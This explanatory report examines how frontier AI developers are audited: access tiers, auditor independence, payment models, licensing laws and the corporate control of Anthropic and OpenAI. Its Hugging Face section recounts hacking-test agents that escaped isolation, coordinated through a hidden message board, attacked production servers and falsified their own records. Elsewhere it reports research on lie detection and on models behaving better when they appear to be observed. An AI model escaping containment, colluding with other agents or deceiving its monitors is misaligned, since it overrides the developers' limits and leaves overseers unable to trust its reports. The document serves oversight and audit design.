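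The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Cost is unlikely to stop them, because a $1 million audit would be little more than 1 percent of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4.

The forecast for AAL-2 seems to have been too optimistic. By early December 2026 no developer appears to have published an audit labelled AAL-2. OpenAI's November agreement gives its four assessors at least as much technical access as AAL-2 requires, but it leaves out most of the company's governance. Reaching AAL-3 by early 2027 is very unlikely, because auditors would have to move from this limited scope to continuous oversight of a whole company within a few months. Brundage and colleagues made their dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 conditional on large investments starting soon.

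### Giving access without creating a new leak

Engineers distinguish three tiers of access to a model. With *black-box* access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs. *Gray-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. *White-box* access covers everything, including the weights.

Each tier gives the auditor more evidence and a thief more opportunities. If Larkfield's auditor took the weights back to another office, the audit would weaken the custody it was supposed to check. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* treats the balance between useful access and the danger of theft or disclosure as unresolved. Brundage and colleagues suggest several safeguards, mostly borrowed from other industries:

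- In a *clean room*, an isolated physical or digital workspace, people can analyse secrets without taking them away. Companies use clean rooms when they investigate a business they may buy.
- A *clean team* may see confidential material but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. An audit firm that also worked for Larkfield's rival could keep a separate team for each.
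- For on-site reading, the auditor works at the company's offices under controlled conditions or uses a monitored laptop that the company issues.
- Compartments limit each specialist to one part of the evidence. Biologists need the unfiltered model but not the storage logs, while security specialists need the logs but not the model.
- Secure hardware can run the auditor's tests on the company's model while hiding each side's secrets from the other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined on Nvidia H100 chips, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

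Dividing auditors' access into compartments can hide flaws that span more than one of them. If nobody on the audit team sees both the login system and the weight store, nobody will notice that an AI agent can approve its owner's request. The lead auditor therefore needs access across the compartments, even if only on site.

The company should not be able to watch the tests either, because it could then train its next model to pass them. The same applies to tests of its custody of the weights, since if Larkfield knows in advance which storage accounts the auditor will try, it can fix those before the test.

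Evaluators have a voluntary standard for independence, access and transparency, but it would not secure enough access for AAL-2. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the standard covers access to AI systems, data and documents, but does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. An assessor could therefore meet the standard without asking an engineer how the two-person rule works in practice.

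The contract should also settle what happens if the company refuses a request. Some refusals are legitimate, since export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information and privacy law limits access to some datasets. Brundage and colleagues recommend quick, independent mediation of these disputes. If the company gives no adequate reason for refusing, they want the auditor to count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors may.

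*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a scheme in which an assessor rates each stage of an AI system's life from 1 to 4, where 1 means that access was inadequate. The lowest stage rating becomes the overall rating, so Larkfield could not improve its rating by hiding its weakest department. The overall rating alone would not show good work at other stages, but the scheme also reports a rating for each stage.

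### How much access a question needs

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what auditors gain from deeper access. They varied how far into a model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much compute the auditor had. They simulated the auditor with a *probe*, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit, and measured compute by the number of adjustable values in the probe. They ran every combination 64 times.

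One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models on artificial data to sort cases into two classes. For moderately large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

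In another task, the auditor had to detect a developer that answered queries with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. The researchers used 1,500 more small classifiers and scored each probe by how well it separated manipulated responses from honest ones, with 0.5 equal to guessing and 1 perfect. A probe given only the final predictions stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it made. Adding the model's raw score raised the average by 0.08, and adding all its internal layers raised it by roughly another 0.11.

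The third task was to detect lies by four language models that anyone can download: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of parameters). The probes scored an average of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internal layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to the layer nearest the output, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and access to that layer. Access to deeper layers added almost nothing, except on Mistral, where more data could also substitute for access.

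These scores fell sharply on new types of lie. With the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the type they had trained on but 0.67 on others. For one type, the Llama and Mistral probes did about as well as guessing. Training on more transcripts often worsened performance on new types, perhaps because the probes learned details peculiar to the original type. An auditor who chose a lie detector for its score on the type of lie it was trained on would trust it far too much.

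Goyal and colleagues conclude that a company and an auditor can sometimes trade one resource for another. If Larkfield will not show its model's internals, it could instead offer many more queries for a fairness audit, but extra queries would be almost useless for catching substituted answers. The exact rates of exchange are much less useful than the general finding, because two of the tasks used tiny classifiers, none of the language models was at the frontier in late 2026, and a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

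The researchers also tested only models and had no company logs, minutes or invoices to examine, though they suggest extending their method to internal documents and logs. Querying a model clearly cannot replace such records in an audit of weight custody, because an auditor could query Larkfield's model any number of times without learning who had copied it.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It intended the AI agents to work in isolation and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

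OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. The seven agreed questions, one added at OpenAI's request, covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work.

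Within that scope, the researchers had unusually deep access. They read unredacted transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits to have OpenAI's models analyse the material. That sum alone falls within the estimated cost of an entire AAL-1 audit, so the estimates may be too low for investigations with this much data. The analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had given a misleading picture.

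The investigation nearly ended with too little evidence. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, during which it supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers warned that much of the activity seemed to be missing, and when OpenAI checked, it found that they had roughly 30 percent of it. OpenAI invited them back and provided about 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had, chosen by a simple search that they could verify. The enlarged set captured a little over 90 percent of activity on the message board. The researchers learned only then that agents had falsified parts of their own records, in small experiments that affected about 7 percent of the transcripts.

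Working on site caused further gaps, because the researchers wrote much of the report after leaving, when they could no longer look things up. They marked several details they could not confirm. OpenAI also limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR nevertheless stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

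The narrow scope matters more for governance. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned fixes. Relevant events also fell outside the period the investigators covered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen both message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, a month before the period began. Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July, after the period ended.

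Another warning came during the agreed dates, but the agreed questions did not cover it. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the improvised message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A governance auditor would want to know who had the authority to stop it, what those people knew and why the observation from May had not reached them. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the alert, but outsiders have only OpenAI's account of how it handled the warnings. METR's team did not see that account before publication and did not check it.

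The case also shows the risk of auditing only the public product. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The tests had run without those protections, and OpenAI had not monitored the agents' reasoning as it did for much of its other internal work. An auditor who examined ChatGPT in June could have written an accurate and favourable report while agents were breaking into OpenAI's internal systems.

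METR had argued for a broader investigation that would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. It acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported, and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. Speed was a reasonable priority in August, but it does not justify a narrow scope in an annual audit. Larkfield's contract could let the auditor extend the audit period back to the first warning and forward to the day the company contained the incident. It should also give the auditor a way to test whether records are complete, and a right to return to the premises to check the draft against those records.

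## Choosing an independent auditor and paying for the work

A right to return to Larkfield's premises is of little use if the auditor is afraid to annoy Larkfield. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both forbid fees that depend on the result, but an auditor on a fixed fee may still expect to lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that they can keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

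### Testing for independence

The people appointing an auditor cannot directly observe whether it is impartial, so they look at its ties to the developer. They can ask it to disclose its income by client over the past three years, its shareholdings and donors, its earlier contracts with the developer, and the employment history of everyone on the audit team.

Brundage and colleagues report that in other fields, a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's annual fees typically counts as a threat to the firm's independence. Frontier AI may have too few companies for auditors to stay under these limits. A firm that audited only the six signatories of the White House accord, for equal fees, would get 16.7 percent of its income from each. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to meet a 15 percent limit and ten to meet a 10 percent limit. AI may therefore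 need a higher limit, though auditors could also find clients outside frontier AI.

The calculation should also include free services, such as the credits OpenAI gave METR for the Hugging Face investigation. An auditor should value these services at list price and disclose them alongside its fees.

Brundage and colleagues say that lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the team should disclose theirs. They don't propose a complete ban because so many AI experts hold such shares, and former employees of a private company may struggle to sell quickly. Donations can create a similar tie. If a foundation whose wealth is mostly Larkfield stock supplies a third of a nonprofit auditor's budget, a report that lowers the share price also reduces the wealth of the auditor's main funder.

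Consulting causes a different problem. If the auditor advised Larkfield on its two-person rule last year and now finds that engineers can bypass the rule, it has to admit that its own advice failed.

People also move between developers and auditors. An engineer who ran Larkfield's weight storage until March should not audit it in June, and an auditor who hopes to join Larkfield in July has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions. If a long period would exclude too many experts, they would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors.

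Many AI auditors are also researchers who want early access to models. Larkfield could pay the full fee and still punish a critical report by giving the auditor's researchers its next model a month after everyone else. A contract that fixes access several years ahead would make this harder.

Finally, someone should check who can hire and dismiss the auditor. If Larkfield's chief executive can do both alone, he can ask three firms how they would treat a few old administrator accounts and hire the most lenient. Larkfield could give this power to a board committee, use standard contract terms and let a dismissed auditor publish the reasons for its dismissal.

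### An auditor with one large client

Suppose Larkfield pays $4 million a year to an audit firm whose total income is $10 million. The fee is 40 percent of the firm's income. For that share to fall to 15 percent, the firm's income would have to grow to about $27 million, and for it to fall to 10 percent, to $40 million. At $250,000 of income per employee, a firm with $40 million would have 160 staff, and the whole field had perhaps a few hundred people at the end of 2025.

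The firm now discovers three accounts that bypass the second approval. Its managers think that reporting them would raise the chance of losing Larkfield by 30 percentage points. Larkfield's fees over three years total $12 million, so the expected cost of reporting is 0.3 × $12 million, or $3.6 million. If they leave the finding out, the managers see a 5 percent chance that someone will expose them and all their other clients will leave. That puts the expected cost at 0.05 × $18 million, or $0.9 million, so the firm expects to make more money by keeping quiet.

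If Larkfield supplied only 10 percent of the same total income, reporting the accounts would cost the firm 0.3 × $3 million, or $0.9 million, while staying silent would cost it 0.05 × $27 million, or $1.35 million. The firm would then do better to report them.

More checking can have the same effect as a smaller fee. If a second auditor repeated one audit in four and always caught omissions, the original firm would lose on average 0.25 × $18 million, or $4.5 million, by staying silent, which is more than it would lose by reporting honestly. These probabilities are invented, and the calculation leaves out conscience and legal liability.

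Larkfield might still have to hire this firm if no other firm is competent. In that case, Larkfield should publish the 40 percent figure, commit to the contract for three years and pay a second firm to repeat the weight custody tests.

### Who pays and who chooses

The accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor. This approach is quick, needs no new law, and makes the company that creates the risk pay for the audit. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote one of the state's new auditor laws, has warned that such contracts can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

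An auditor's concern for its reputation may not be enough to keep it independent. Defenders cite that concern as a safeguard, and Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed because it approved Enron's accounts, but the risk of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving them. Enron also supplied far less than a tenth of Andersen's income, so a limit on the share of a firm's income that comes from one client would not have flagged the risk. The people appointing an auditor should therefore also ask how much the lead auditor's own pay depends on the client.

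With a pooled fund, every developer pays a levy and the fund pays the auditors. If six companies contributed $2 million each, the fund could pay for $12 million of audits, and no company could cut its auditor's fee to punish unfavorable findings. The fund does much less to protect auditors' independence if each company still picks its own auditor, because lenient auditors would get more of the work. Companies that ran the fund together might also agree to keep audits cheap.

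If a regulator assigns auditors, companies can't shop for a lenient one. CalMatters reported that the experts advising California recommended in November that the state consider this. But officials might choose a firm without the right skills, or send a hostile one to a company the government dislikes. They could reduce the risk of favouritism by drawing at random from a long enough list of qualified firms.

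An insurer that pays for the audit wants an accurate answer because it loses money if it underestimates the risk. But it has no financial stake in losses above the policy's limit. If Larkfield has $500 million of cover, a $10 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $500 million one, and stolen weights might cost it nothing. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to help mainly with the everyday risks of using AI systems, and much less with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They also report that some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI.

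Having the company pay the auditor is the only one of these models that all six signatories could use by 31 December. In the long term, the evidence suggests that someone other than the company should choose and pay the auditor.

### The Gujarat experiment

That evidence comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system over two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

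Their sample contained 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the others under the old one. For the chosen plants, they made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

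Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most.

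Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much random assignment or pooled payment would achieve alone. The changes worked partly because a second engineer could measure the same chimney and compare the numbers. Much of an audit of compute and weight custody can be checked the same way, since a second auditor can count the same chips or match the same 412 accesses against approvals. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether Larkfield's staff feel free to object to a launch, so repeat checks and accuracy bonuses would work badly for that question.

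Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant that broke the rules, which gave the owners a reason to respond to honest reports. A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. Random assignment is also harder when each newly assigned firm has to learn a developer's systems and gain access to some of its most valuable secrets. The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires and checks them, but weaker evidence about how much safer an AI company would become.

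### Licensing and supervising auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has supervised the financial auditors of public companies in the United States since the Enron scandal. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit body for AI. Governments would approve its standards, and it would accredit auditors, inspect their work and punish serious failures. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. They suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members and reserving many seats for people outside the AI and audit industries, so that no single interest controls the body.

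California has gone furthest in passing laws on auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that the law, signed on 9 September, creates a public registry and bars unregistered auditors from conducting "covered" audits from 1 January 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains that these are audits of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An audit done only to satisfy the White House accord would probably not be covered.

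Registration does not prove competence, because auditors mainly have to describe their services, credentials and procedures to register. The conflict-of-interest rules are stricter. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months.

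Legislators weakened AB 1405's rule on auditors taking jobs at companies they audit. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept a job there during the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends.

A companion law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved IVOs. They must show the state their expertise in assessing AI risks and report every year on matters including their methods and any funding that bears on their independence. Under an early version of the bill, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The final law makes an audit relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive, which gives developers less reason to seek a lenient auditor.

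The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because it feared California would add another set of rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported them. Governor Gavin Newsom then brought forward the state's deadlines by executive order (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). In November he released further proposals, including mandatory independent testing throughout training and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

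The June discussion draft that preceded the federal FRONTIER Act, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have put a centre in the Commerce Department in charge of IVOs. The centre would have licensed them, set conflict-of-interest rules and had the power to suspend or revoke licences. It could have recovered its costs through fees on IVOs and large developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that IVOs would have audited each large developer twice a year and had to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to law enforcement. The FRONTIER Act adds a yearly review by GAO, Congress's audit office, of whether auditors remain independent of AI companies. GAO could expose a pattern of dependence but would not control the licences.

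| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What it does about auditors |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registry due by 1 December 2027 under the executive order | Bars unregistered auditors from covered audits from 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted; criteria for IVOs due by 1 May 2027 under the executive order | Creates a voluntary tier of IVOs |
| California's November proposals | Recommendations only | Would license auditors and make independent testing compulsory |
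| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted | Tells a state commission to study IVOs and recommend legislation; regulates nobody yet |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Would license and discipline IVOs for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Would license IVOs and review auditors' independence every year |
| Oversight board for AI auditors | Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Would accredit auditors and inspect their work |

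An auditor hired under the accord this month therefore needs no licence and has no specialist supervisor.

### The shortage of auditors

Excluding experts with conflicts of interest shrinks an already small pool of auditors. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it lacks the expertise for. At Larkfield, the auditor would need people who understand chip clusters, storage security and model training, and AI companies can usually pay such people more than an auditor can.

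Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional firms work with small specialist ones, under a lead auditor who is responsible for the whole audit. They also suggest training academics and offering separate credentials for fields such as biosecurity. The shortage of auditors is less severe for weight custody because information security already has many experienced testers, although they may need help with the AI-specific parts.

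Legal risk may deter some audit firms. If Larkfield's share price fell after an honest report, a lawsuit could ruin a small auditor even if the auditor eventually won. Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow professional standards. They also warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

### Evaluators inside the company

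On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier companies to verify a slowdown in AI development. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Newsom's executive order asked for advice on a similar requirement for all large frontier developers, under which IVOs would periodically audit them on site.

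The case for embedding evaluators is that visitors miss things, as METR's researchers nearly did at OpenAI. An embedded evaluator could notice an alert the day it appeared and ask the person on call why the test was still running. Chiodo agrees that auditors need access to people, and says that even a million documents can be useless.

He nevertheless called Amodei's understanding of the task "extremely naive". He argues that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks become friends with the people they are supposed to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement invites "cultural capture". Both also distrust Anthropic's plan to keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material. Amodei says the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable,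 but an outsider would need to see the unredacted text to check that.

Embedding might also affect the models' behaviour. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator using a company account might see slightly better behaviour than a customer would.

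A resident auditor who likes Larkfield's engineers will still find three unapproved accesses in the log, and a colleague can repeat the count. Friendship is much more likely to bias the auditor's judgment of whether the engineers' explanation is good enough. Larkfield's auditor could therefore keep a small team on site to gather evidence, replace its members every year, and leave the conclusions to colleagues who have never worked there.

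## Checking who legally and financially controls the developer

Larkfield's safety committee can refuse to launch a model, but its refusal means little if someone can replace the committee within a week. The auditor needs to know who outside management could overrule a safety decision, how, and how quickly. Shareholders can do this by voting, and suppliers, lenders and governments may be able to do it even if they have no votes.

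### Tracing the powers

The auditor first checks how the developer's shares and votes are divided, since an owner's portion of each can be very different. Suppose Larkfield has 100 million shares. Its founder owns 20 million that carry ten votes each, and all the other shares carry one vote each. The founder then has 200 million of the 280 million votes, or 71 percent, despite owning a fifth of the company. Where a fund or holding company owns shares, the auditor finds out which people decide how it votes.

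The auditor next reads the documents that grant special powers: the charter (the company's basic rules), any shareholder agreements, and the deed of any trust that holds shares. For each power to appoint, remove or veto, the auditor records who holds it, what majority they need to use it, and when it expires. An investor with 3 percent of Larkfield's votes may have a contractual right to block new share issues. If Larkfield were running out of cash, that investor could refuse to let it issue shares to raise more until it launched a delayed model.

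The auditor also lists every contract that gives an outsider rights over weights or compute. A cloud provider may hold a copy of a model to serve its own customers, and its licence may let it keep serving the model after Larkfield has withdrawn it for safety reasons. Another clause may let the provider suspend service if Larkfield pays late.

Finally, the auditor considers what would happen in a merger, an insolvency or a change of control. A buyer can usually replace the board once the deal closes. In an insolvency, the weights may be Larkfield's most valuable asset, and an administrator who has to raise money for creditors might sell them to a bidder with no safety framework. The auditor checks whether lenders have a claim on the weights and whether anyone could refuse a buyer on safety grounds.

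The auditor can test how these powers combine by supposing that the safety committee rejects a model on Monday and asking who could have it on sale by Friday. If Larkfield's charter lets shareholders act in writing without a meeting, the founder could replace the board on Tuesday. The new board could appoint a new committee on Wednesday, which could approve the launch on Thursday. Nobody would have broken a rule, so the auditor should report that the committee's veto depends on the founder's consent.

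Powers that exist on paper may also fail in practice. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that any company claiming someone can stop an AI system should name that person, give a date and a measurable number, and either point to a stop that somebody has used or tested or acknowledge that there has been none. An untested power may still work, but the auditor should describe it as untested.

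### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. It listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus describes five classes of common stock, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*:

| Class | Holder | Voting power | Financial stake |
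|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other shareholders | One vote per share, together 49.9 percent on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | Generally none | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

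The trust is meant to have five independent trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It elects four of the seven directors, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the trustees objected to a launch, they would have to persuade their four directors to stop it or replace them with people who would.

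The trust took years to acquire this power. Under the original design, it would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that its appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026.

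The founders' special share is newer still. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the prospectus and finds no such share in the first. Anthropic added it in a later amendment, along with a rule that if the founders cannot agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as everyone else's votes. An auditor who had mapped Anthropic's ownership in the spring would have had to redo the work in the autumn.

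The share is also hard to remove. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO*, it lapses only if a supermajority of the founders redeem it, or if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days and a further 450-day transition ends. Even then, shareholders would need 85 percent of all Class A shares to take the trust's four seats. A buyer with 84 percent could control only the other three seats, a minority of the board.

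The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if they act together with the employees who hold Class E shares. Public investors have no equivalent power. The number of votes each of those employees has depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. A few dozen people might be enough to overrule the trust, so an auditor would want to know the exact majority required and see a list of the largest Class E holders.

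Anthropic has also planned for the trust's stock passing to someone not committed to its mission. Directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This safeguard is weaker than the trust because a duty to balance several interests leaves directors a lot of discretion. The same report notes that Anthropic is using a Nasdaq exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. She chairs the board and is the chief executive's sister. An auditor should record that a senior manager helps choose candidates for the body that supervises management.

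### OpenAI's foundation and its undertakings

At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The foundation owns about 26 percent of the company, according to Whitehead's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, but its control comes from a special class of stock that lets it appoint every director. This stock, called Class N, is unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting shares of the same name.

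OpenAI set out its foundation's powers over the company in undertakings to two state attorneys general in October 2025, who agreed in return not to oppose its restructuring. Under the memorandum it signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the company needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, merge, sell material assets or create most kinds of new shares that carry a vote on directors. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, whereas Anthropic's directors have to weigh both.

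The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend all the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

An auditor who reads the memorandum closely will find several points to follow up:

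- The foundation has these powers only while it holds its Class N stock, and its own board may decide to give the stock up.
- The foundation has the "sole" power to appoint directors, but the word is missing from the clause on removing them. The auditor should check the company's charter to see whether other shareholders can remove a director.
- The limit on new voting shares exempts Class B shares issued for an acquisition, so the auditor needs to know what those shares can vote on.
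- The foundation can block a sale of material assets, but a licence that lets a partner run the weights might not count as a sale.

Under its memorandum with California's attorney general, OpenAI must give the state at least 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that removes the foundation's right to appoint directors. The memorandum doesn't give the attorney general an express veto, but the notice gives the office time to hire experts at the foundation's expense and go to court. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the state's written consent.

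One undertaking required at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, to have no seat on the company's board within a year of the restructuring. That deadline passed in late October 2026, so an auditor can now easily check compliance by comparing the two lists of directors. The overlap matters because someone on both boards supervises decisions they helped to make. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that nearly every foundation director was also on the company's board.

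The contracts with Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime investor and cloud provider, need a separate review. Fortune (2025) reported that, under terms announced in October 2025, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models until 2030 or until the arrival of artificial general intelligence was verified, whichever came first. OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. An auditor would ask whether the companies have since changed these terms, whether Microsoft may also hold weights, and whether the safety committee could stop Microsoft from using a model it already has.

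### Developers inside larger companies

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so its auditor has to examine Alphabet too. Alphabet's executives can change DeepMind's budget or leaders, and a promise by DeepMind binds them only if Alphabet has also adopted it. Whitehead notes that Alphabet's share structure lets its founders keep voting control with a minority of the equity.

xAI is now part of SpaceX, where one founder's control is even tighter. Elon Musk holds roughly 85 percent of SpaceX's votes, and only a vote of the share class he controls can remove him, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk is building a form of capitalism*. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns about 14 percent of the company and casts about 61 percent of the votes. All ten shareholder proposals there failed in May 2026, The Business Times reports.

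Meta and xAI have both promised an independent board committee under the White House accord, but each company's founder has enough votes to replace the committee's members. An auditor can still check whether the members are independent of management in other ways, but should state plainly that the founder can replace them.

### Suppliers that are also investors

Google and Amazon have almost no ordinary votes at Anthropic, so an auditor who checked only the share register would underestimate their influence. Anthropic has promised to pay $111 billion for Google's cloud computing, $110 billion for Amazon's and $31 billion for Microsoft's, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to thezvi's account of the draft prospectus.

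Some of Anthropic's suppliers also finance it. The Legal 500 reports that Google agreed to buy $30 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, and that the chipmaker Broadcom agreed to buy $42 billion. Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion of shares in a sale reserved for suppliers, according to The Business Times. Google and Amazon also distribute Anthropic's models and compete with them, and Anthropic told investors that these overlapping roles could create conflicts of interest.

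One ratio gives a rough idea of how dependent Anthropic is on future growth. The Business Times puts its total commitments at about $900 billion, nearly all for compute. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $67.2 billion at an annual rate:

> $900 billion ÷ $67.2 billion per year ≈ 13.4 years of revenue

Anthropic's payment commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue at its current size, but the immediate danger is smaller than that suggests, because some contracts run to 2045 and revenue grew by 47 percent in that quarter alone. About $70 billion is due within a year, slightly more than annualised revenue. Before its share offering, Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and investments, enough to cover almost two years of payments at that rate. It is unlikely to run out of money next year, but it would be much more exposed if growth stalled after that.

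The auditor should check that both sides of a ratio like this cover the same things. Earlier reports put Anthropic's commitments at about $450 billion, but that figure covered only cloud agreements. The company has also signed $451 billion of data-centre leases that have not started.

Commitments of this size make it expensive to delay a release. If Anthropic held back a model for three months, it would lose the revenue but still owe the same payments. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that if growth arrived a year late, "you go bankrupt". A high ratio gives an auditor good reason to examine the launches that came just before a large payment or a fundraising round, though it can't show whether financial pressure changed a particular decision.

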